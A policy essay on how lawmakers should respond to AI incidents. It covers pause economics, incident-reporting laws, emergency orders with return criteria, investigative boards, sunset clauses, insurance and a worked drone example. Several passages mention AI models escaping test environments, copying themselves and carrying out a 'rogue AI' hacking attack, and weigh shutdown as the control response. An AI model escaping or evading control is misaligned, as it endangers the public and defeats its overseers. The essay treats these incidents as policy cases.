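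*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) counts only people who are alive now. They will all die without a drastic advance in medicine, so Bostrom compares building superintelligent AI to risky surgery for a fatal disease. If people have 40 years left on average and a successful superintelligence would give them 1,400, building it raises their life expectancy unless the chance of disaster is above 97%.

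That figure concerns whether to build it at all, but a rule after an incident usually concerns when. About 0.8% of the world's population dies each year. If those people would otherwise have lived to benefit, a one-year pause helps people alive today only if it cuts the chance of disaster by roughly 0.8 percentage points. A pause could easily do that if safety researchers make real progress during it, but not if companies just wait. Bostrom's paper favours moving quickly towards the capability and then pausing briefly before full use, and warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

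Neither economist nor philosopher can say how much safer AI becomes per month of delay, which is the number that matters most here. Amodei and Lifland disagree about it. Amodei thinks good choices can make the risk very small without stopping development, while Lifland thinks nobody is within a year or two of knowing how to make superintelligent AI safe. The models still show that a person who cares about future generations should accept long delays for small gains in safety, while a person who cares mainly about people alive today should require larger gains.

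### Waiting for proof

One response to this uncertainty is to wait for better evidence. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on frontier models in 2024, arguing that regulation should rest on empirical evidence. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that the evidence is biased in ways that favour doing nothing.

Companies hold much of the evidence on AI risks and disclose what suits them. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023, for example, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Researchers also study what is easy to measure, and there is no data on an unprecedented disaster until it happens. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, nine successful launches had encouraged engineers to neglect warnings. The companies that regulation would affect also fund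 much AI research.

Casper and colleagues add that industries have used calls for more evidence to delay regulation over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. They chose those examples with hindsight, and someone could make a similar list of alarms that weakened after further study, such as the one over illnesses at Love Canal. The history therefore shows that demands for proof can be cynical, but not how often they are wrong.

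The point about data is stronger, and it also applies to the evidence on backfiring rules. Economists can count deaths from coal smoke and extra driving, but not the deaths that a reactor shutdown prevented by averting an accident. Anyone looking for measured harm will therefore find more cases of overreaction than of successful caution, even if both are equally common.

Casper and colleagues want rules that produce evidence, such as duties to document and disclose risks, to come before rules on what companies may build. This is compatible with the position they criticise, which asks for strong proof before "highly committal" policy. Requiring a company to report what its models do hardly restricts it, so it needs less proof than a ban. The July incident supports their case for disclosure rules, because the public learned of it only after the victim spoke up.

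### How weak rules can backfire

Political compromise usually produces a weaker rule than the sponsors wanted. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses game theory to show how a weak rule can make a product less safe. In the game, one company builds a general-purpose AI model and a second adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. The first company decides how much to spend on safety, then the second does, and they share the revenue.

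In a simplified example, two companies each earn $1 million for every point of safety in the finished product, and adding x points costs a company x² million dollars. Without regulation, each adds half a point, because adding more would cost it more than it would earn. The product ends up with 1 point of safety, and each company makes a profit of $750,000.

Now suppose the government requires only the second company to deliver at least 0.9 points of safety. The developer can then spend nothing on safety, because the law will force its partner to make up the difference. The developer makes $900,000, the partner is left with $90,000, and safety falls from 1 point to 0.9. Any requirement between 0.75 and 1 has the same effect.

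A requirement of 1.2 points on the second company would raise safety but eliminate that company's profit. Regulating both companies gives the best result. If the developer must provide at least 0.6 points and the finished product must reach 1.2, safety rises by a fifth and each company makes $840,000, more than it made with no rule. Even without a rule, each would have been willing to invest more if it could have trusted the other to do the same. This example keeps the split of revenue fixed. Laufer and colleagues let the companies bargain over it, and they find the backfiring effect across a wide range of settings.

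No one has observed this theoretical effect in an AI market. Developers also care about lawsuits and reputation, which would limit how far they could cut safety. But the conditions for the effect are common enough to take seriously. A frightened legislature might well regulate the hospitals and banks that use AI, because they are familiar and easy to inspect, and leave the developers alone. Londono's observation about the veto also suggests that a watered-down federal law is more likely. A weak rule on developers would avoid this effect, though it could still be too weak to matter.

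### Preventing the accident that causes the backlash

People who worry about overreaction also have a reason to want some regulation early. CNAS's *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* (2025) argues that a single large AI disaster could turn the public against AI, as reactor accidents turned people against nuclear power. It cites statistical work associating Three Mile Island with a 72% fall in reactor construction worldwide, and adds that countries were more than 90% less likely to build nuclear plants after Chernobyl than before.

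Those figures almost certainly overstate the effect of the accidents, since the American slowdown began before either of them, but the argument doesn't depend on exact figures. Suppose an AI disaster would lead to a panicky ban that caused 50,000 deaths from substitution. A modest rule that lowered the chance of such a disaster by two percentage points would prevent 1,000 expected deaths from the ban, on top of any lives it saved by preventing the disaster. That would offset all the deaths from substitution in the earlier example.

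The events since July are mild evidence against the idea that a prominent incident must lead to a ban. By early December the companies had paused briefly and resumed, one state had sued, and Congress had passed nothing. But nobody died in the Hugging Face incident, and the Lion Air crash also led to little action until a second 737 MAX crashed. If the next escape harms people, lawmakers will choose among the proposals that exist at the time. The proposal that reached the House within two days of the disclosure was for a power to switch models off.

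## Designing rules for the weeks after an incident

Lawmakers who act within days of an incident, as House members did after the Hugging Face break-in, tend to use whatever is already available. A regulator who wants to avoid a rule that raises total harm therefore has to do much of the work before an incident, starting with collecting data that is hard to reconstruct afterwards.

### Counting use as well as failures

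The ban formula compares harm rates, which are injuries divided by amount of use. If ten people are harmed after following a chatbot's medical advice, the chatbot could be dangerous or safer than a doctor, depending on whether a thousand people asked it or a hundred million. European officials could calculate the rate of vaccine clots in 2021 because health services had counted the doses. Outsiders can calculate Waymo's national crash rate because the company chooses to publish its mileage, which the federal rule on crash reports doesn't require.

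The new AI laws mostly require reports on failures alone. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours, according to the statute's text on Counsel Stack, a legal database. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline instead of 15 days, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Under the act's text, in New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, a report must contain the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the company was using the model internally. California's list is similar. Neither list includes how much people use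 the model or what they use it for.

Both laws also define incidents narrowly. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The Hugging Face attack hurt nobody, and a state official told a hearing in August that it "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Pho's Mission Local article *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). New York's definition has the same injury requirement, so a similar attack might escape that law too. OpenAI itself later asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (2026). In November a state report recommended wider incident reporting, among other changes, but the proposals are not yet law, according to Governor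 of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

The European Union's AI Act covers more ordinary products. It will require providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or school pupils, to report serious incidents to national regulators. But amendments published on 24 July 2026 postponed the rules for these systems, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for systems built into products such as lifts and toys, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The duty to report incidents will cover few systems before then. Makers of the most powerful general-purpose models already have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

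Adding usage figures to these reports would take little extra work, since most AI companies already measure use to bill their customers. By 2 September 2027, the European Commission must publish guidance and a voluntary template for monitoring products after sale, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Commission could add a few lines to that template for the number of users and tasks, broken down by broad purpose, so that regulators can calculate incident rates. Companies will object that these figures are commercially sensitive, but New York already exempts incident reports from public disclosure and could treat usage figures the same way.

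Requiring too much reporting would be a mistake. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues warn that broad or vague duties can discourage reporting or bury officials in poor data. They would make reporting compulsory only for severe, narrowly defined events and voluntary for the rest. Even a perfect reporting system would miss open-weight models, because nobody tracks how people use them on their own computers. Those models are a likely substitute after a ban, so officials would still have to estimate the harm rate of the substitute from surveys and guesswork.

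### Preparing before anyone knows what to regulate

The US pause of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine in 2021 lasted only ten days, partly because the country had a standing committee of vaccine advisers. The committee met the day after the pause began and again nine days later, when it voted to resume. An agency that has to find its experts, agree on its procedures and request its first data after an accident will take much longer, and it will be tempted to ban everything in the meantime.

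In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) of LawAI, a research institute on AI and law, argue that governments should prepare for AI in this way on a very large scale. Their reasons are that nobody can predict what advanced AI will do, that rules are hard to change once made, and that expertise takes years to build. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now, but spend almost without limit on being able to regulate well later. They propose reporting duties, protection for whistleblowers, model testing, better security at AI companies, and a reserve corps of private-sector experts whom officials could call on in an emergency.

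They also favour if-then rules, which take effect only when a specified event occurs. For example, a law could require a developer whose model escapes from a test environment to halt similar tests until an outside auditor has checked the isolation. Lawmakers could debate such a rule calmly, before an accident. It is hard to choose a trigger that will still make sense when the rule is needed. California's vetoed frontier-model bill of 2024 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock would let an agency define which models are covered and update the definition, whereas New York wrote a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ training operations into its statute.

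One objection is that an agency with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock reply that most of their measures gather information or hire people, which an agency can hardly abuse, and that elected politicians should supervise the rest. They leave out wider emergency powers because a government could turn them against its critics. They cite a contract dispute this year in which the US defence department appeared to them to abuse such powers to punish Anthropic.

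Their caution is reasonable, but it leaves a government few options in the first days after a serious accident except to sue, plead or rush through a law. California's November report, by contrast, proposes letting the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. A proposed ballot initiative, summarised by the state's Legislative Analyst's Office, would let a new commission issue emergency orders against imminent catastrophic harm. Such a power would be safer if the law required each order to name the function it stops, give reasons that a court can review, and end on a fixed date. The governor's summary proposes the power with little detail on its limits.

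### The first days: a narrow order with a way out

An emergency order should stop whatever failed and leave the rest running. California's order to Waymo did this, but it set no deadline and no numerical standard for the cars' return to freeways. Under an order with both, the company would know what to fix and the agency would have to justify any extension.

Under American drug law, the Drug Enforcement Administration can ban a new street drug for two years, and then for one more at most, while it gathers evidence for a permanent decision. The agency's 2018 emergency ban on chemical relatives of fentanyl was due to end in 2020, but Congress extended it repeatedly and made it permanent in 2025. The ban may have been justified, but its expiry date didn't force a permanent decision on time.

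Return criteria are conditions, stated in advance, for ending a restriction. Aviation regulators set detailed criteria for the 737 MAX, including new software, rewiring, extra pilot training and a test flight for each plane. But they published the final list in November 2020, when they lifted the grounding, 20 months after it began. Criteria announced in the first week would have to be rougher, and a regulator should be free to revise them as investigators learn more, provided it explains why.

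Criteria also fail when no company could meet them. When Anthropic's model Fable went offline, the government required the company to close a gap in the model's safeguards before it could return, but that gap may be inseparable from the model's skill at programming. Separating the failed function is often harder for a general-purpose model than for a car, because the same parameters are used to write code, give medical advice and chat with teenagers, so the order may have to restrict certain users or settings instead. If a model has escaped and is copying itself, those restrictions aren't enough. The right order is to shut down everything it can reach, and the harm from a few days of diversion is a minor concern.

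### An investigator who cannot punish anyone

After an American plane crash, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) finds the cause, and the FAA decides what to change. The board can demand evidence but cannot fine anyone or write rules. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) examines reporting systems in nine industries and finds that few both learn from accidents and punish people for them. A company that expects a fine will consult its lawyers before it talks to investigators. Companies are more willing to cooperate with the NTSB because it has no regulatory power and lets outside parties take part in its investigations. American law also keeps the board's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages.

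Aviation has a similar arrangement for near misses. The FAA has NASA run its confidential reporting system because pilots are more candid with an agency that cannot take away their licences.

The separation also helps because a regulator that has approved a product has a reason to think it is sound. The FAA was in this position with the 737 MAX, and an AI regulator that licenses models would be in the same position after one of them failed.

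The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has already investigated an AI accident. In March 2018, a test car run by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Nine weeks later, the NTSB reported that the car's sensors had detected her about six seconds before impact, and that Uber had set emergency braking to be off whenever the computer was driving. In its final report, 20 months after the crash, the board added that the software had not been designed to expect pedestrians outside a crossing. The short early report contained nearly everything a regulator needed. It is the better one to copy, because a final report on a chatbot after 20 months would describe a model that the company had already replaced.

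An AI board would have trouble finding independent investigators, because few people understand frontier models and most of those who do work for the companies or hope to. The NTSB has the same problem in a milder form, because it relies on engineers from the manufacturer it is investigating. An AI board's evidence would consist of logs that a company can delete, so the law would have to require companies to preserve them. METR's work on the Hugging Face attack shows that outsiders can reconstruct such an event in about a month, but a board should not have to depend on a company's goodwill.

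### Writing down what people will switch to

An emergency order gives lawmakers time to ask where users will go, a question they usually skip after an accident. US federal agencies already have instructions to ask it. Circular A-4, the White House budget office's guide to regulatory analysis, tells them to look beyond a rule's direct effects and consider important ancillary benefits and countervailing risks. One of its examples is the harm to safety from stricter fuel-economy standards for light trucks.

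The Biden administration replaced the 2003 circular in November 2023 with a revised version that kept the basic approach, and in January 2025 President Trump ordered the budget office to bring back the 2003 text. The change affects discount rates, among other things, but the duty to consider countervailing risks remains.

The circular guides federal agencies, mainly on rules with large economic effects. It does not bind Congress, state legislatures or a state motor-vehicle department, and these bodies have made nearly all the restrictions on AI so far. An agency can also skip some of the usual steps in an emergency.

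A state could fill the gap with a one- or two-page estimate that names the main substitutes, gives a range for the share of users who will move to each, and compares the harm rates. The estimate should also state the break-even diversion share, which is the share of users who would have to switch for the rule to cause as much harm as it prevents, because that shows how much the uncertainty matters. The FAA only assumed how many families would drive if infants needed their own seats on planes, but its conclusion would have held even if only one family in 500 had done so. If the break-even share falls in the middle of the plausible range, the estimate doesn't support a confident decision either way, and the legislature should know that before it votes.

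### Ending a rule on schedule

Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, makes the best-known case for sunset clauses in crisis laws in *Regulating in the Dark* (2012). She argues that Congress passes major financial laws almost only after a crisis, when it knows least about what went wrong. It therefore adopts existing proposals, some of which have little to do with the crisis, and checks and balances then make them very hard to repeal. After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, for example, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required listed companies to pay for an audit of their internal controls. The cost fell heavily on small firms. Regulators repeatedly postponed the requirement for the smallest ones, and Congress exempted them in 2010.

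Romano proposes that such laws expire after about five years unless Congress, with better information, votes to renew them. The description of lawmaking fits the responses to Love Canal and Three Mile Island, and the flavour bans that followed the vaping injuries.

The same year, John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, objected that the proposal gets the politics backwards. He argued that ordinary investors pay enough attention to defeat the financial industry's lobbyists only during a crisis. A sunset clause would reopen the fight a few years later, when the public has moved on, the lobbyists are still at work, and the industry is strongest.

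The Patriot Act, which Congress passed six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, is evidence both for and against expiry dates. Sixteen of its surveillance powers were due to expire at the end of 2005, and early in 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent without a searching review. But one of the two that stayed temporary was the basis for the government's bulk collection of phone records. Edward Snowden revealed the bulk collection in 2013, and Congress ended it when the power came up for renewal in 2015. The expiry date was useful because new information had come out by then.

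Whether a rule should expire by default probably depends on who is organised. If a rule protects scattered people, such as pedestrians, from a rich industry, Coffee's worry is serious, and the rule should stay in force while an independent body reviews it on a fixed date. Expiry is the safer choice if an industry gains from the restriction and the people harmed are scattered, as when limits on nuclear power benefited coal producers and exposed the public to more smoke. If the big AI companies supported a restriction on open-weight models, it would be a good candidate for a sunset clause.

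### Pricing the risk through insurance

Mandatory insurance could discourage dangerous AI without a ban. Suppose a company must insure against the damage its system causes, which averages $20 million a year. The premium will be at least $20 million a year. If a safer version would cause an average of $5 million, switching would save the company about $15 million a year. The government wouldn't need to know how the system works.

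Insurance also makes people careless, because somebody else pays for the accident. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurers do enough to outweigh this by inspecting customers, setting conditions or charging careless ones more. Insurers have sometimes spread better safety practices, but at other times they have underpriced risks to win business or encouraged box-ticking. Trout concludes that insurance helps most with catastrophic accidents that hurt outsiders. Outsiders can't punish a company the way customers can punish it for a bad product, and a company has little more reason to fear a loss of ten times its assets than one just large enough to bankrupt it.

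Trout proposes a narrow legal requirement for frontier developers to insure against catastrophes. It would encourage them to form a specialised insurer, ideally one they own jointly, and would bar each company from insuring itself. Trout works for a company that insures AI, but the company did not fund the research. The nuclear industry has a comparable arrangement. After Three Mile Island, utilities set up a mutual insurer. It bases premiums partly on inspection grades from the industry's own safety institute, so each member has a reason to care how the others run their plants.

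Insurance covers only what a company is liable for, and no court had held a chatbot company liable for a death by late October. No insurer could pay for the worst catastrophes. Premiums also raise prices, which can push users to a substitute, just as a safety standard can. This is more likely if only one side of the market has to insure, and people who run a downloaded model at home pay no premium.

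### A worked example: the drone and the cable

The numbers in this example are invented. A company uses AI-piloted drones to deliver meals in a large city, making 2 million deliveries a month, 400,000 of them after dark. One night a drone hits an unlit cable and falls on a street market, injuring 12 people. Videos of the crash spread immediately, and the mayor promises to ground every drone.

Before the accident, the city had required the company to report deliveries as well as injuries. Drones had injured about 1 person per million deliveries by day and 2 per million at night. Motorbike couriers, the main alternative, injure 5 people per million deliveries by day and 8 at night, including the couriers themselves. The reports also show that the company updated its software three weeks before the crash.

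By day two, the drones have made 1.2 million daytime deliveries since the update and injured one person, which is a normal rate. They have also made 300,000 night deliveries and injured 12 people, or 40 per million. All 12 were injured in a single crash, so the true night rate could be anywhere from 2 to 40 or more per million. The regulator guesses that 40% of lost deliveries would go to motorbikes.

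Grounding the daytime drones for a month would prevent 1.6 injuries and cause 3.2. Grounding the night drones would cause about 1.3 injuries from motorbikes, and would prevent 0.8 if the crash was a freak event or 16 if the update caused it. The night order would therefore add a net half an injury in the first case and prevent a net 15 or so in the second. The regulator signs it for 30 days, renewable once with published reasons.

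The repaired drones can return only after they approach an unlit cable 3,000 times in tests without a failure. By a standard statistical rule, that result would mean the true failure rate is very likely below 1 in 1,000. At that rate, if night flights meet such a cable once in 100,000 trips and a crash injures 12 people, the remaining risk is at most 0.12 injuries per million deliveries.

In week six, an independent investigator reports that the update had damaged the drones' ability to see thin objects in the dark. The company repairs the fault, passes the test, and resumes night flights at the old rate of 2 injuries per million. The city council still wants a lasting rule. One proposal would ban night flights permanently. The other would require a better sensor, which would halve night injuries to 1 per million but raise prices enough to lose 15% of night deliveries.

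The company, which opposes the ban, estimates that 70% of lost deliveries would go to motorbikes. But the emergency order was also an experiment. Courier firms report that while the drones were grounded they carried extra night deliveries equal to only 10% of those lost. Most customers cooked, or ate earlier. The regulator suspects that a permanent ban would push more people to motorbikes than a temporary one, and adds a middle estimate of 30%. With 4.8 million night deliveries a year, the change in yearly injuries is:

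| Share of lost deliveries that move to motorbikes | Permanent night ban | Sensor requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (measured during the order) | 5.8 fewer | 4.9 fewer |
| 30% (regulator's guess for the long run) | 1.9 more | 3.8 fewer |
| 70% (company's estimate) | 17.3 more | 1.5 fewer |

The ban raises total harm if more than 25% of deliveries move to motorbikes, and the evidence is consistent with shares above and below that. The sensor requirement reduces harm unless more than about 96% move. At the measured share, the ban leads to slightly fewer injuries than the sensor requirement, but it also ends 4.8 million deliveries a year that people wanted. The council can choose the sensor requirement without settling the dispute over how many deliveries would move to motorbikes.

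The council sets a review after three years because it would learn little from an earlier one. With about 4 million night deliveries a year, it would expect 4 injuries in the first year if the sensors work and 8 if they don't. Chance could easily hide that difference. After three years it would expect 12 or 24, a difference that is easier to detect.

### Where the sequence breaks down

The company had the best data on its own customers and a reason to exaggerate how many would turn to motorbikes. Real AI companies will be in the same position. Gailmard and colleagues list this gap in information among the main obstacles to regulating AI. They compare the US AI Safety Institute's 2024 budget of $10 million with a single $4 billion investment in Anthropic. New York's law prohibits misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but that probably doesn't cover an inflated guess about where users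 will go. A company that wants a rival restricted has the opposite incentive, to say that nobody will switch to anything worse.

A regulator can check a company's claim against information from people with different interests, as the city did with the courier firms. Rival apps, market research panels and short emergency orders can all provide this check. None of them works if the substitute leaves no records, as with a model that someone runs at home. In that case, a regulator should treat the company's estimate as an upper bound and check whether the rule would still seem worthwhile if the true figure were half as large.

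Another complaint is that people get hurt while the analysis is being done. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), Carnegie's report on SB 53, describes this as an "evidence dilemma": rules made too early may entrench mistakes, and waiting may leave people exposed. In the drone case, the emergency order removes much of the dilemma because it stops the likely cause within days. Six more months of analysis would then delay a rule that prevents at most 4.9 injuries a year, so waiting would lead to about 2.5 injuries at most. A hasty ban could have added up to 17 injuries every year. Delay does much more harm where nobody has the power to issue an emergency order, as with frontier models in the United States today. Industries that dislike a rule will also ask for one more study, so the law should set a deadline for the estimate and let lawmakers proceed without it if it is late.

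The hardest case is a catastrophe that has never happened. The drone calculation worked because drones and motorbikes both hurt people often enough to provide data on the harm.

Nuclear regulators partly get around this by studying near misses. The NRC examines events at American reactors and estimates how likely each one was to lead to core damage. An AI regulator could do the same with escapes from test environments, which is a strong reason to lower the reporting threshold that the Hugging Face attack fell below. But the regulator would also need to know how likely an escape is to lead to a catastrophe. Suppose there are 20 escapes a year and a catastrophe would kill 10 million people. If 1 escape in 5,000 would lead to a catastrophe, the expected toll is 40,000 deaths a year. If the chance is 1 in 5 million, it is 40. Reasonable experts could hold either view, and developers' reports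 won't settle which is right.

Decisions about these risks will rest on judgement, which is worst in the week after an accident. If-then rules are therefore more valuable here than anywhere else in the sequence. If a legislature has agreed during a calm period what restrictions an escape should trigger and what evidence would end them, it has less to improvise when an escape happens.
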